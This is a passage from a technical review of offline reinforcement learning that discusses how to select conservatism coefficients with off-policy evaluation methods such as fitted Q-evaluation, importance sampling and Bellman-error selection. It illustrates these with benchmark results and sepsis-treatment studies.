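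- Behaviour cloning (64 policies) imitates every logged action.
- Critic-regularised regression (128 policies) also imitates logged actions, but gives more weight to those that the critic values highly.
- D4PG (64 policies) trains the actor only to maximise the critic's value, so nothing holds the policy near the data.

All three methods used the same critic loss, so differences in how easy the policies were to evaluate came from the policy updates. Cloning needs no critic, but the researchers trained one alongside the policy. They then ran fitted Q-evaluation once for every policy and compared the estimates with actual returns.

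The critics from training overestimated returns on all ten tasks, most for D4PG, less for critic-regularised regression and least for cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG had the highest estimated returns from its own critic but performed worst, as described in the first section. Fitted Q-evaluation reduced overestimation for every algorithm, but its estimates for D4PG on the humanoid tasks were still considerably too high.

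For cloning and critic-regularised regression, the rank correlation between fitted Q-evaluation's estimates and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it was quite low for D4PG, and errors in the D4PG estimates also made it quite low when all three algorithms were ranked together. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies better than the training critics did in all cases.

Regret@5 was often close to zero for the two methods that stay near the data, but a user can achieve this only by running five policies. Paine and colleagues compared this result with the policy of median value, which is a lenient comparison because the best of five randomly chosen policies would on average be at about the 83rd percentile. Low regret@5 is therefore less impressive than the rank correlations, and it is little evidence of how well the ranking would serve someone who can deploy only one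 policy.

Other ways of summarising the critic worked less well. Averaging its values over all logged states was slightly worse than averaging them over initial states. Comparing its values on successful episodes with its values on all episodes was also worse, even with the best of several thresholds for success. The average Bellman error did poorly.

### What the 256 policies varied

These results provide less evidence about tuning a conservatism coefficient than one might expect from 64 policies. The researchers used two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and eight training lengths between 50,000 and 225,000 steps. Apart from training length, there were only eight combinations of settings. The learning rates differed by a factor of 100, so some policies had probably learned much more than others. A high rank correlation may partly reflect how easy it is to distinguish a barely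 trained policy from a fully trained one.

The search included only one conservatism coefficient, β in critic-regularised regression, with values of 0.1 and 10. It works like the inverse of implicit Q-learning's κ, so a larger β makes the policy more conservative. In the earlier two-action example, the learned policy takes the rare, better action 94% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 10% of the time at β = 10, which is nearly pure cloning. A test with only these two values can't show whether fitted Q-evaluation distinguishes a β of 0.5 from a β of 1, the kind of choice a user tuning the coefficient faces.

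The logs were also favourable because they gave the critic a wide range of actions to train on. Most came from entire training runs of online agents, from early failures to later successes, and the manipulation runs also drew on human demonstrations. Paine and colleagues did not investigate how much data the method needs or how the source of the data affects it.

### Evaluation error grows as conservatism falls

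The three algorithms range roughly from full imitation to no constraint, and evaluation error increased as the constraint weakened. A simple calculation shows why the same is likely to happen within one algorithm when changing its conservatism coefficient weakens the constraint.

Suppose that a candidate policy takes an unlogged action in a fraction p of the next states in the log, and that the critic overrates such an action by b more than it overrates logged ones. Let e be the critic's average error on logged actions. Each target contains the next value, so the error feeds back into itself, and after many rounds

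e = γ · (e + p · b), which gives e = γ · p · b / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ) is 99. If b equals the reward for one step, the estimate for a policy that leaves the data in 1% of states (p = 0.01) is too high by about one step's reward. At 10% the error is about 10 steps' reward, and at 50% it is about 50. A looser constraint raises p, and it probably raises b as well, since the data constrain the critic's estimates less at points further from the data.

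The calculation assumes that the errors all have the same sign. If the critic overrates some unlogged actions and underrates others, the errors partly cancel. But there is no reason to expect them to cancel fully, since Paine and colleagues found that the estimates for D4PG on the humanoid tasks were still too high after re-evaluation.

An error that grows as the constraint loosens is worse for selection than random noise of the same size, because it favours the loosest settings, as in the first section's table of four policies. It does not affect the ranking if the true returns differ by more than the errors. Among strict settings, both the errors and the differences in return tend to be small, since all the policies resemble the data. Fitted Q-evaluation is thus most reliable among strict settings, where the choice has little effect on return. If it ranks the loosest candidate first, the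 user has good reason to distrust the result, especially when the next stricter candidate has a similar estimate.

### A benchmark that separates near and distant policies

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) designed the benchmark in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* to account for the distance between the policy and the data. They collected 10 to 96 policies for each task and ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value. They scored estimators by absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k, and split the tasks into two groups.

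In one group of nine tasks, the data come from online training and cover many states and actions. The candidates are offline policies trained on those same data with different hyperparameters. This setup resembles that of a user who has trained policies with different conservatism coefficients on one logged dataset. The tasks range from balancing a pole, with one action dimension and 40,000 transitions, to making a humanoid run, with 21 action dimensions and 3 million transitions.

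The other group uses D4RL data from sources such as random policies, trained policies and human demonstrations. Some of the human datasets contain only 5,000 to 11,000 transitions. Most of the candidates are snapshots from online training, which did not constrain them to stay near the logged data. An offline user would not have such snapshots, but a policy trained with a very loose constraint on narrow data could end up just as far from the logged data. A single sweep may therefore contain candidates that belong in both the easier and the harder group.

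Fu and colleagues compared six kinds of estimator, including fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling (which reweights logged rewards) and learned models of the environment. Newer energy-based transition models learn to predict the next state and are then used to simulate the candidate policy. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes them as the state of the art on this benchmark and significantly better than previous methods. A user with enough computing power might therefore do better with a learned model than with fitted Q-evaluation.

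*STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares fitted Q-evaluation with other estimators on the medium data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using ten of the benchmark's policies per robot and five random seeds. The policies vary in ability, so the task is to separate weak policies from strong ones, as in the D4RL part of the original benchmark. This is easier than choosing between neighbouring values of a coefficient. An estimator could do well on the benchmark and still be unable to rank the top quarter of configurations in Omi and colleagues' sweep, because those configurations' scores differed about as much as scores from repeated seeds.

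### Direct tests on one coefficient

Jeong and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their method trains a set of environment models and a set of critics, combines their predictions into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and uses μ − ψσ as the critic's target. The conservatism coefficient ψ weights the penalty on uncertainty, so a larger ψ is more conservative. Multiplying all rewards by 100 should also multiply μ and σ by 100, so ψ depends less on the reward scale than α does in conservative Q-learning.

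The researchers chose ψ from 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 by running the policies in the simulator. They then checked, on six D4RL datasets, whether fitted Q-evaluation would have led to the same choices. Scores are again on the 100-point scale.

| Dataset | Best ψ in the simulator | ψ chosen by fitted Q-evaluation | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
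| HalfCheetah, full-replay | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Walker2d, full-replay | 2 | 3 | 18.5 |

The estimates clearly contained useful information about ψ. The choices matched on four of the six datasets, and choosing at random among four values would match at least that often only about 4% of the time. The full rankings are stronger evidence. On every dataset, the estimated order had at most one pair of neighbouring candidates swapped, for a rank correlation of 1.0 or 0.8. A random order would be that close one time in six, and on all six datasets, if they are independent, about once in 47,000 attempts.

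However, the loss was not always small when the correlation was 0.8. On Walker2d's full-replay data, fitted Q-evaluation swapped the top two candidates, which reduced the score from 107.8 to 89.3, still far above the 39.8 averaged by the policy that produced the data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the same kind of mistake lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

Both mistakes were towards a stricter setting than the best one, whereas the calculation above predicts a bias towards looser settings. Perhaps even a ψ of 0.5 kept the policies close enough to the data for the evaluation error to stay small. The check did not include a ψ of zero. Jeong and colleagues did test an existing method that amounts to removing the penalty, and it failed to learn useful policies on 11 of 18 datasets. A selection method would need to reject such candidates, so leaving them out made the check easier.

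A fixed ψ of 2 would have been the best candidate on three of the six datasets and the second best on the other three, while fitted Q-evaluation picked the best on four and the second best on two. On the two datasets where fitted Q-evaluation missed the best candidate, always using 2 would have given the same score on one and 18.5 points more on the other. It would have scored lower on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and Walker2d's medium data, where fitted Q-evaluation chose correctly. A user would not have known in advance that 2 was a good default, but the test doesn't show that evaluating each candidate offline beats a sensible fixed value. The test also left out Hopper and the random, medium-expert and expert data for the other two robots, so it included none of the narrow expert data on which evaluation might be hardest.

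Ranking by the training critic can also work under suitable conditions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained policies for holding buses at stops to prevent bunching. Their training log contained 50 simulated morning peaks with no deliberate holding, from a simulator with travel times fitted to GPS records of a 43-stop route in Chengdu. They treated random road delays as holds, which gave them artificial actions to learn from. They then ranked the policies by the critic's average value at the end of training and tested each one for 100 episodes in the same simulator.

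The rank correlation was 0.67. The policies fell into two clear groups, one with very low returns and one with much higher returns, and the critic's values separated them well. For two equal-sized groups, an estimate that separates them perfectly but orders the policies at random within each has an expected rank correlation of 0.75. The result is therefore consistent with a critic that detects failed training runs but can't rank the successful ones.

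That might be enough for the bus operator. The best policy overall kept the standard deviation of the gaps between departures to 96 seconds, with an average hold of 28 seconds. One of the five policies that the critic valued most achieved 98 seconds with the same average hold. The other four ranged from 111 to 125 seconds, so the operator would have to try all five to find the good one.

The method has no conservatism coefficient, so the study does not test one. Its special setting, η, controls how strongly a random delay counts as a hold when the researchers construct the training data. The critics also underestimated returns, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the many low-reward situations in the log. The artificial holds depended on random travel times rather than bus spacing, so they covered a wide range of actions. This gave the training critic less opportunity to overrate unfamiliar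 actions than in most offline problems.

### The evaluator has settings too

To run fitted Q-evaluation, the user must choose a network size, a learning rate, a loss function and a number of updates. A poor choice can change the ranking. The obvious way to find a good one is to compare the estimates with true returns, but the user doesn't have those, so choosing the evaluator is difficult for the same reason as choosing the policy. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) treats the choice of evaluator as a selection problem of its own.

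Paine and colleagues avoided tuning the evaluator by using the default settings from an existing implementation of critic-regularised regression for all ten tasks. They examined only the number of updates, on the four standard control tasks. The rankings were mostly stable and did not generally get worse with longer training. The exception was D4PG on the pole-balancing task, where the estimates eventually diverged, so the evaluator's settings may matter most for the least constrained policies. They also found that predicting a distribution of returns instead of only the average gave similar estimates, apart from a few outliers from runs that had ended early. They call tuning the evaluator an open problem.

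Implementation choices can matter enough that Fu and colleagues' benchmark includes two versions of fitted Q-evaluation, with different loss functions and network designs, as separate methods.

Users also have to choose an estimator. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares four policies that retrieve the rules an insurer needs when deciding whether to approve a treatment. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked implicit Q-learning first (−0.17), ahead of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (−0.34). A form of importance sampling reversed these two, but both estimators agreed on third and fourth place. The paper describes the orderings as consistent with the policies' actual performance, but a user who could deploy only one policy would choose a different one depending on the estimator. Implicit Q-learning's actual return was positive, so fitted Q-evaluation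 got the sign wrong, though this would not affect the ranking if it underestimated the other policies by a similar amount.

A user can check an evaluator by applying it to the behaviour policy. The log contains that policy's actual returns, so the user can discard any evaluator that fails to reproduce their average. However, this tests the evaluator only on logged actions. Jeong and colleagues point out that, when evaluating the behaviour policy, the target can use the recorded next action instead of one chosen by a policy. An evaluator could therefore pass the check without having to extrapolate, and then badly overestimate the value of a loosely constrained candidate.

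A user can also repeat the evaluation with several network sizes, learning rates and random seeds. If the top candidate changes each time, the estimates are too noisy to separate the leading policies, and the more conservative one is probably the safer choice. If it stays the same, the ranking is stable, but the evaluators may share a bias because they all learn from the same log. Repeating the evaluation also multiplies the computation required. In Paine and colleagues' study, each policy trained for at most 225,000 steps and each evaluation took 250,000, so evaluating a policy even once took more updates than training it.

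Choosing an evaluator may still be easier than choosing a coefficient. A ranking only requires the evaluator's errors to be similar in size across the candidates, and one set of evaluator settings ranked the more constrained policies well on tasks as different as balancing a pole and steering a humanoid from camera images. Those settings are a default transferred from other tasks, like the defaults that Omi and colleagues drew from their sweep. The evidence for them comes entirely from simulators and mostly from varied logs, so they are least certain to work for a user with a small log from a single cautious behaviour policy.

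## Choosing treatment policies from hospital records

Choosing a conservatism coefficient is hard with hospital records, because nobody can ethically try several learned policies on patients to see which coefficient was best. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a common test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals and each of the two treatments into five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions per interval. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

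Medical researchers often evaluate treatment policies by importance sampling, which needs no critic. It uses the outcomes of real patients and gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the candidate policy would have chosen.

### Reweighting patients' outcomes

Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

w = product over t of π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t),

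where π is the candidate policy and β is the behaviour policy, here the clinicians. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's return by w and averages over the patients. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients.

Suppose that clinicians choose evenly between treatments A and B, and that the candidate policy chooses A 80% of the time. Each A in a record multiplies the weight by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each B multiplies it by 0.4. An invented log has five patients with two decisions each:

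| Patient | Treatments | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | Survived | 2.56 |
| 2 | A, A | Survived | 2.56 |
| 3 | A, B | Survived | 0.64 |
| 4 | B, A | Died | 0.64 |
| 5 | B, B | Died | 0.16 |

The survivors' weights add up to 5.76. Ordinary importance sampling divides this by 5 and estimates a survival rate of 115%, which is impossible. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, 6.56, and gives 88%.

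The ordinary form is right on average over many logs, but its estimate from a single log can be far from the true value. In the sepsis data, returns could only lie between −100 and 100, yet Gottesman and colleagues found ordinary estimates that were too large by many orders of magnitude. The weighted form always stays within the range of observed outcomes but is somewhat biased in small samples. With a single record, it returns that patient's outcome whatever the candidate policy is, as Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*. The weighted form remains a standard measure, and *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses it as one of three on the newer MIMIC-IV data.

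Both forms need the behaviour policy β, which is unknown for a group of doctors, so researchers estimate it from the log. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* includes a sensible check on this estimate. It compares the death rate that the estimated policy implies with the actual rate among held-out patients.

A deterministic candidate policy makes the problem much worse. It gives every action but one a probability of zero, so a single disagreement with the clinicians reduces a patient's weight to zero. If clinicians choose between two treatments with equal probability, the chance that a record matches the policy over 20 decisions is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. A log of 100,000 patients would probably contain no match.

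### How many patients an estimate rests on

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. For the five patients above, it is 6.56² / 13.95, or about 3.1.

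Gottesman and colleagues used a more generous definition, the number of patients with a non-zero weight. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average counted towards the estimate for their learned policy. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a policy has fewer chances to disagree with the clinicians during a short stay. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. A very strict constraint therefore doesn't guarantee a usable estimate if the final policy is deterministic. A policy that copied the clinicians' probabilities would give all 3,855 patients a weight of 1.

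The effective sample size falls quickly as the constraint loosens. The average weight is 1, and if the decisions are independent and alike, the average squared weight is (1 + D)^T for T decisions. D is the measure of departure from the behaviour policy used in the theorem for conservative Q-learning. So in a large log of n patients, the effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + D)^T. The next table gives this estimate for 4,000 patients with 20 decisions each, whose clinicians give a rare treatment 10% of the time.

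| How often the policy gives the rare treatment | D | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4,000 |
| 15% | 0.03 | 2,312 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 486 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 3 |

The noisiest estimates are the most likely to come out highest. Suppose two policies would both save 80% of patients. The estimate for the more conservative policy rests on 486 patients and will usually fall within four points of 80%. The estimate for the looser policy rests on three patients and will come out at 100% about half the time. A user who picks the highest estimate will therefore often pick the looser policy, even though it is no better.

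A minimum effective sample size prevents this, but the minimum is itself a kind of conservatism coefficient. In the example, a minimum of 200 would rule out any policy that gives the rare treatment more than about 22% of the time, however well the treatment works.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated conservative Q-learning on a stroke registry. With α at 4.0, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, far below the 10% that the study cites as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. The largest weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

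*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 held-out patients for a policy based on a learned critic. Although the researchers had capped the ratio for each decision at 20, one patient had almost all the weight, so a weighted estimate for that policy would reflect little more than that patient's outcome.

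Some researchers compress the weights instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* limits the range of the cumulative weights because long records made the estimates unstable. More equal weights steady the estimate but also pull it towards the average outcome in the log, so policies with different coefficients look more alike than they are.

### Choosing BCQ's threshold for sepsis treatment

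In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023), Tang, Makar and colleagues used a minimum effective sample size to choose the probability threshold in discrete BCQ, which is a conservatism coefficient. They used records of 19,287 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and set aside 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The reward was 100 if a patient survived 48 hours, so a policy's value is its survival rate in percent.

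One study compared ordinary BCQ, which learns about each of the 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors independently, with a version whose critic adds separate values for the two treatments. For each version, the researchers tried eight thresholds from 0 to 0.999 with five random restarts and saved the policy every 100 updates up to 10,000, which gave about 4,000 candidates. Among candidates with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation patients, about 7% of that group, they kept the one with the highest weighted estimate.

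The rule chose a threshold of 0.5 for both versions, which forbids any action less than half as probable as the clinicians' most likely one. On the test patients, the results for the version with separate values were:

| | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated survival at 48 hours | 91.62% ± 2.12 | 90.29% ± 0.51 |
| Effective sample size | 178 | 2,894 |

The policy's advantage of 1.3 points is smaller than its standard error, so the test doesn't show that the policy is better than the clinicians. The effective sample size also fell below the minimum that the policy had met on the validation patients. With errors this large, the estimates could hardly distinguish a threshold of 0.5 from 0.3 or 0.75 unless survival under the resulting policies differed by several points.

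The minimum of 200 came from earlier work. Raising it makes the estimate more trustworthy but leaves fewer candidates, so the best remaining estimate stays the same or falls. When Tang and colleagues repeated the selection with other minimums, the version with separate values generally kept its advantage over ordinary BCQ, with a similar or slightly lower effective sample size. These results support their comparison of the two versions but don't show which minimum to use.

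A policy can also pass this test and still leave out an important treatment. The two selected policies each agreed with clinicians about 62% of the time, but ordinary BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in an interval. Doctors typically give these larger doses to critically ill patients. The researchers suggest that these patients were too few and too varied for ordinary BCQ to learn what the larger doses did. Neither the overall agreement nor the effective sample size would have revealed this omission, so it helps to compare the recommended doses directly, especially for the sickest patients.

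### Comparing estimators on simulated patients

Real records can't show whether a selection method picked the right policy, so *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) used a sepsis simulator with eight treatment combinations and at most 20 decisions per patient. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies that differed in network size, learning rate and training length, then ranked them with 10,000 validation episodes. They averaged the rank correlations over ten repetitions.

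| Estimator | Rank correlation | Main computing cost for 96 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 | 20 rounds of training for each policy |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | One model of the behaviour policy |
| Learned model of the patients | 0.66 | One set of models, plus simulated episodes for each policy |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 | The costs of the first two estimators, plus extra critic predictions |

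The doubly robust estimator uses a critic to reduce the noise in importance sampling. In theory, it is reliable if either the critic or the importance weights are accurate, but here it ranked policies worse than the critic or importance sampling alone. Ranking by the training critic's values or Bellman error was worse still, with correlations below 0.3.

Importance sampling did reasonably well because it separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones, although its individual estimates were very noisy. Tang and Wiens therefore proposed selecting policies in two stages, first using importance sampling to pick out a promising group and then ranking only that group with fitted Q-evaluation. With a group of 24, fitted Q-evaluation needs 480 rounds of training instead of 1,920. The chosen policy was as good as the one chosen by fitted Q-evaluation alone, or slightly better,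 except when the validation set had only 500 episodes.

They also had to soften the deterministic policies before using importance sampling. A softened policy takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and splits ε equally among the others. This gives every record some weight, but often very little. With eight actions, a uniformly random behaviour policy and ε = 0.01, a patient's weight is 693 times smaller if one recorded action differs from the preferred one than if they all match. At ε = 0.1, which gave the lowest regret in their tests, it is 63 times smaller, but the estimate is then for a policy that departs from the preferred action in one of every ten decisions on average.

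This is indirect evidence about tuning a conservatism coefficient. None of the 96 policies used one, and the random behaviour policy covered a much wider range of actions than real doctors would. In a separate test with validation data from a near-optimal behaviour policy, regret was generally slightly higher. Tang and Wiens expect their approach to help with conservative methods too, if the evaluation also excludes rare actions.

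### Splitting a small dataset more than once

Even with a good estimator, a user can choose a poor policy if the log is small and they split it only once into training and validation data. Nie and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of six states and a log of 200 episodes from a random behaviour policy. Only three episodes reach the large reward at the end of the chain. The user needs at least one of them in the training half to learn the best policy and at least one in the validation half to recognise it. A random split puts all three in the same half 24.6% of the time, and the user then chooses a poor policy.

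The remedy is to split the log in half at random several times. For each split, the user trains a policy with each setting on one half and evaluates it on the other. The user then averages each setting's estimates over the splits, picks the setting with the highest average and retrains with it on the whole log. Five-fold cross-validation also averages over several splits, but each validation set has only a fifth of the data, which is often too little for off-policy evaluation.

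The table shows the true average return after retraining. The returns are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best setting available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sepsis, two hidden variables, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Simulated sepsis, nothing hidden, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
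| Two robot arms moving an object, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, medium data | 1304.5 | 1296.9 | 1304.5 | 1392.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 2530.0 | 3481.3 | 3657.8 | 3657.8 |

Five splits did best or tied for best on every task, though they made almost no difference on Hopper's medium data. The benefit also shrank with more data, and on simulated sepsis with 5,000 patients, repeated splitting was only slightly better than a single split.

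Nie and colleagues also report results for choosing among BCQ settings alone, where they varied the threshold (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), the network size and the training length. With 1,000 simulated patients, the chosen combination beat 94% of the others and scored 5.98, compared with 7.86 for the best. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the threshold from network size and training length.

The choice of estimator mattered even more than the number of splits. The 6.75 in the first row came from weighted importance sampling. With fitted Q-evaluation, the best of eight configurations led to a score of 2.84, and the other seven to scores between −14 and −76. Tang and Wiens had found fitted Q-evaluation better on the same underlying simulator, but their policies and evaluators had access to the patient's full state. Nie and colleagues hid the patient's glucose level and diabetes status. Fitted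 Q-evaluation assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, whereas importance sampling requires only the probabilities of the clinicians' choices. Importance sampling may therefore be safer for a small log with incomplete patient records, if the effective sample size is adequate.

Retraining on the whole log after choosing α on half of it can make the policy too conservative. The theorem for conservative Q-learning suggests that the necessary α is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If so, an α chosen on half the log will be about 1.4 times too large for the whole log. Retraining also leaves no unused patients on whom to evaluate the final policy, so a hospital would have to set aside a test group before the first split.

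### Causes of treatment that nobody recorded

All of these methods assume that the record contains every confounder, meaning every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. In the simulator with hidden variables, the simulated doctors couldn't see glucose or diabetes status either, so these didn't influence their choices. But real doctors may act on things that no one enters in the record, such as how a patient looks.

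An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Of 1,000 patients who look identical in the record, half are severely ill. A drug raises survival from 40% to 50% among the severely ill and from 80% to 90% among the others. Doctors recognise the severe cases and give the drug to 80% of them and 20% of the others.

| | Severely ill | Others | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 200 of 400 survive | 90 of 100 survive | 58% |
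| Not given the drug | 40 of 100 survive | 320 of 400 survive | 72% |

In the record, doctors appear equally likely to give or withhold the drug, so importance sampling gives every untreated patient the same weight. It estimates that a policy of never giving the drug would achieve 72% survival, compared with 65% under the doctors. The policy's true survival rate is 60%. The effective sample size is adequate at 500, and neither more patients nor more splits would correct the error.

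A conservatism coefficient offers little protection here. Half of these patients did not receive the drug, so no reasonable support threshold would rule out withholding it. A penalty would limit the harm only if it were strong enough to keep the policy close to the doctors' choices, which would also limit any improvement.

Gottesman and colleagues saw similar errors in the sepsis data. One weighted estimator rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The only patients who counted towards that estimate were those who never received either treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose options that doctors had rarely or never tried for them.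 Conservatism can help with this second error because those options were out-of-distribution.

How researchers prepare the records can also have a large effect. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, which they used as states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tested policies on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and found that resampling the records before training made the policies perform worse. Sepsis researchers do much the same when they divide stays into four-hour intervals. Tuning the coefficient afterwards can't restore information lost in resampling.

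Simpler checks can also mislead. Some studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. A policy looks good if mortality is lowest where the two doses match. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses.

Despite these problems, they argue against discarding the records, because that would be like telling doctors not to learn from their colleagues. They recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors did, and checking the distribution of weights every time. A policy could also offer several reasonable treatments instead of one, which raises the effective sample size and leaves the final decision to a doctor. Clinicians should judge whether the recorded state includes the information they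 would need, because no statistical test can show that nothing is missing.

Analysts can still calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a projected benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study by Kalitmouttou and colleagues on when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, in septic shock. Using data from more than 14,000 patients, they projected that following their learned policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 27% that covers only sampling error. The commentary explains the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole effect. It gives an E-value of 1.46 as an illustration, which is also what the usual approximation gives for a 19% reduction in odds when deaths are common. In the invented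 example, severe illness made treatment four times as likely and at least tripled the risk of death, so a hidden factor of that strength could easily explain a projected benefit of this size.

Researchers can also adjust for confounders that appear in the records. In the stroke study, the doubly robust and fitted Q-evaluation estimates of how much the learned policy would improve outcomes differed by 0.055, well above the study's tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. Both estimates rely on the same records, so they could still share an error. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* warns that an apparent gain over doctors may come from how the doctors chose whom to treat.

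## Selecting a value function by its Bellman error

With importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation, a user chooses a policy by estimating its return. Most offline methods also train a critic, so the user could instead keep the critic that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation and deploy its policy. This requires no return estimates, but the worst-case result by Liu and colleagues, outlined in the first section, shows that it cannot in general avoid the difficulties of off-policy evaluation.

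### Why selecting can be as hard as evaluating

Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of decisions per episode, and returns between zero and a known maximum. An evaluation method is sound if, with high probability, its estimate is within ε of the policy's true value. A selection method is sound if, with high probability, the policy it picks is within ε of the best candidate. Suppose that, whatever behaviour policy collects the data, there is some problem and policy for which every sound evaluation method needs at least N episodes. Then there is also a problem, with two more states and one more decision, for which every sound selection method needs at least about N episodes. (The precision and the permitted chance of failure differ slightly.)

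The proof repeatedly uses a selection method to choose between a fixed reward and the policy being evaluated. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and the method always picks a policy within 1 point of the best.

1. Add a first decision between taking the reward r and running the policy.
2. Add invented records of this decision to the log. The user knows how it works, so can add any number of them.
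3. Set r to 50. If the method picks the fixed reward, the policy is worth at most 51. If it picks the policy, the policy is worth at least 49.
4. Move r to the middle of the remaining range, 25 or 75, and repeat. After seven rounds the range is less than 1 point wide, and its midpoint is within 1.5 points of the policy's value.

All seven choices have to be sound, so the chance of failure in each round must be one seventh of the failure chance the user would accept for the final estimate.

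Liu and colleagues use a corridor-shaped problem to show how large N can be. At each step, the action that the behaviour policy takes least often leads onwards, and every other action leads to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end. With A actions and H decisions, at most one logged episode in A^H gets there, so any sound method needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. With the 25 dose combinations of the sepsis studies and five decisions, at most about one episode in ten million would reach the reward.

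A policy trained with a very loose constraint can take rarely logged actions at every step, so it may resemble the policy that walks down the corridor. Leaving the loosest settings out of a search therefore makes selection easier and limits the damage from a wrong choice.

However, if the logged data are good enough to evaluate every candidate, they are good enough to select among them, and the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

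### What a small Bellman error guarantees

Selecting by Bellman error can need less data than evaluation, but only under stronger assumptions. Liu and colleagues show that the chosen policy's value is, with high probability, within

2H · √(C · (ε_sub + ε_est))

of the best candidate's. C limits how much more often any candidate policy, or an optimal policy, reaches a state and action than the log does. The term ε_est is the error in estimating the Bellman errors, and it shrinks as the log grows. The term ε_sub is the smallest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates, which more data for selection can't reduce.

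The bound is loose. If an episode has 20 decisions with rewards of up to 1, C is 10, and the two error terms add up to 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the chosen policy loses at most 12.6 out of a possible 20.

Fitted Q-evaluation needs the log to cover the candidate policies, but it doesn't need the log to cover an optimal policy or any candidate to have a nearly correct critic. Without such a critic, selecting by Bellman error can fail, as an example in the paper shows. If all of a perfect critic's values are multiplied by 100, it still ranks every action correctly and its policy is still optimal, but its Bellman error is huge. Even with unlimited data, a user selecting by Bellman error would reject it in favour of a roughly correct critic with a worse policy.

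### The variance in the squared error

Estimating the Bellman error from a log is harder than it looks. For a single logged transition, one can compute the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ = Q(s, a) − r − γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. The Bellman error is the average of δ over everything that could have followed s and a. The obvious score for a critic is the average of δ² over the log, but squaring before averaging adds a term, as *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* sets out:

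mean squared TD error = mean squared Bellman error + mean variance of (r + γ · Q(s′, a′)).

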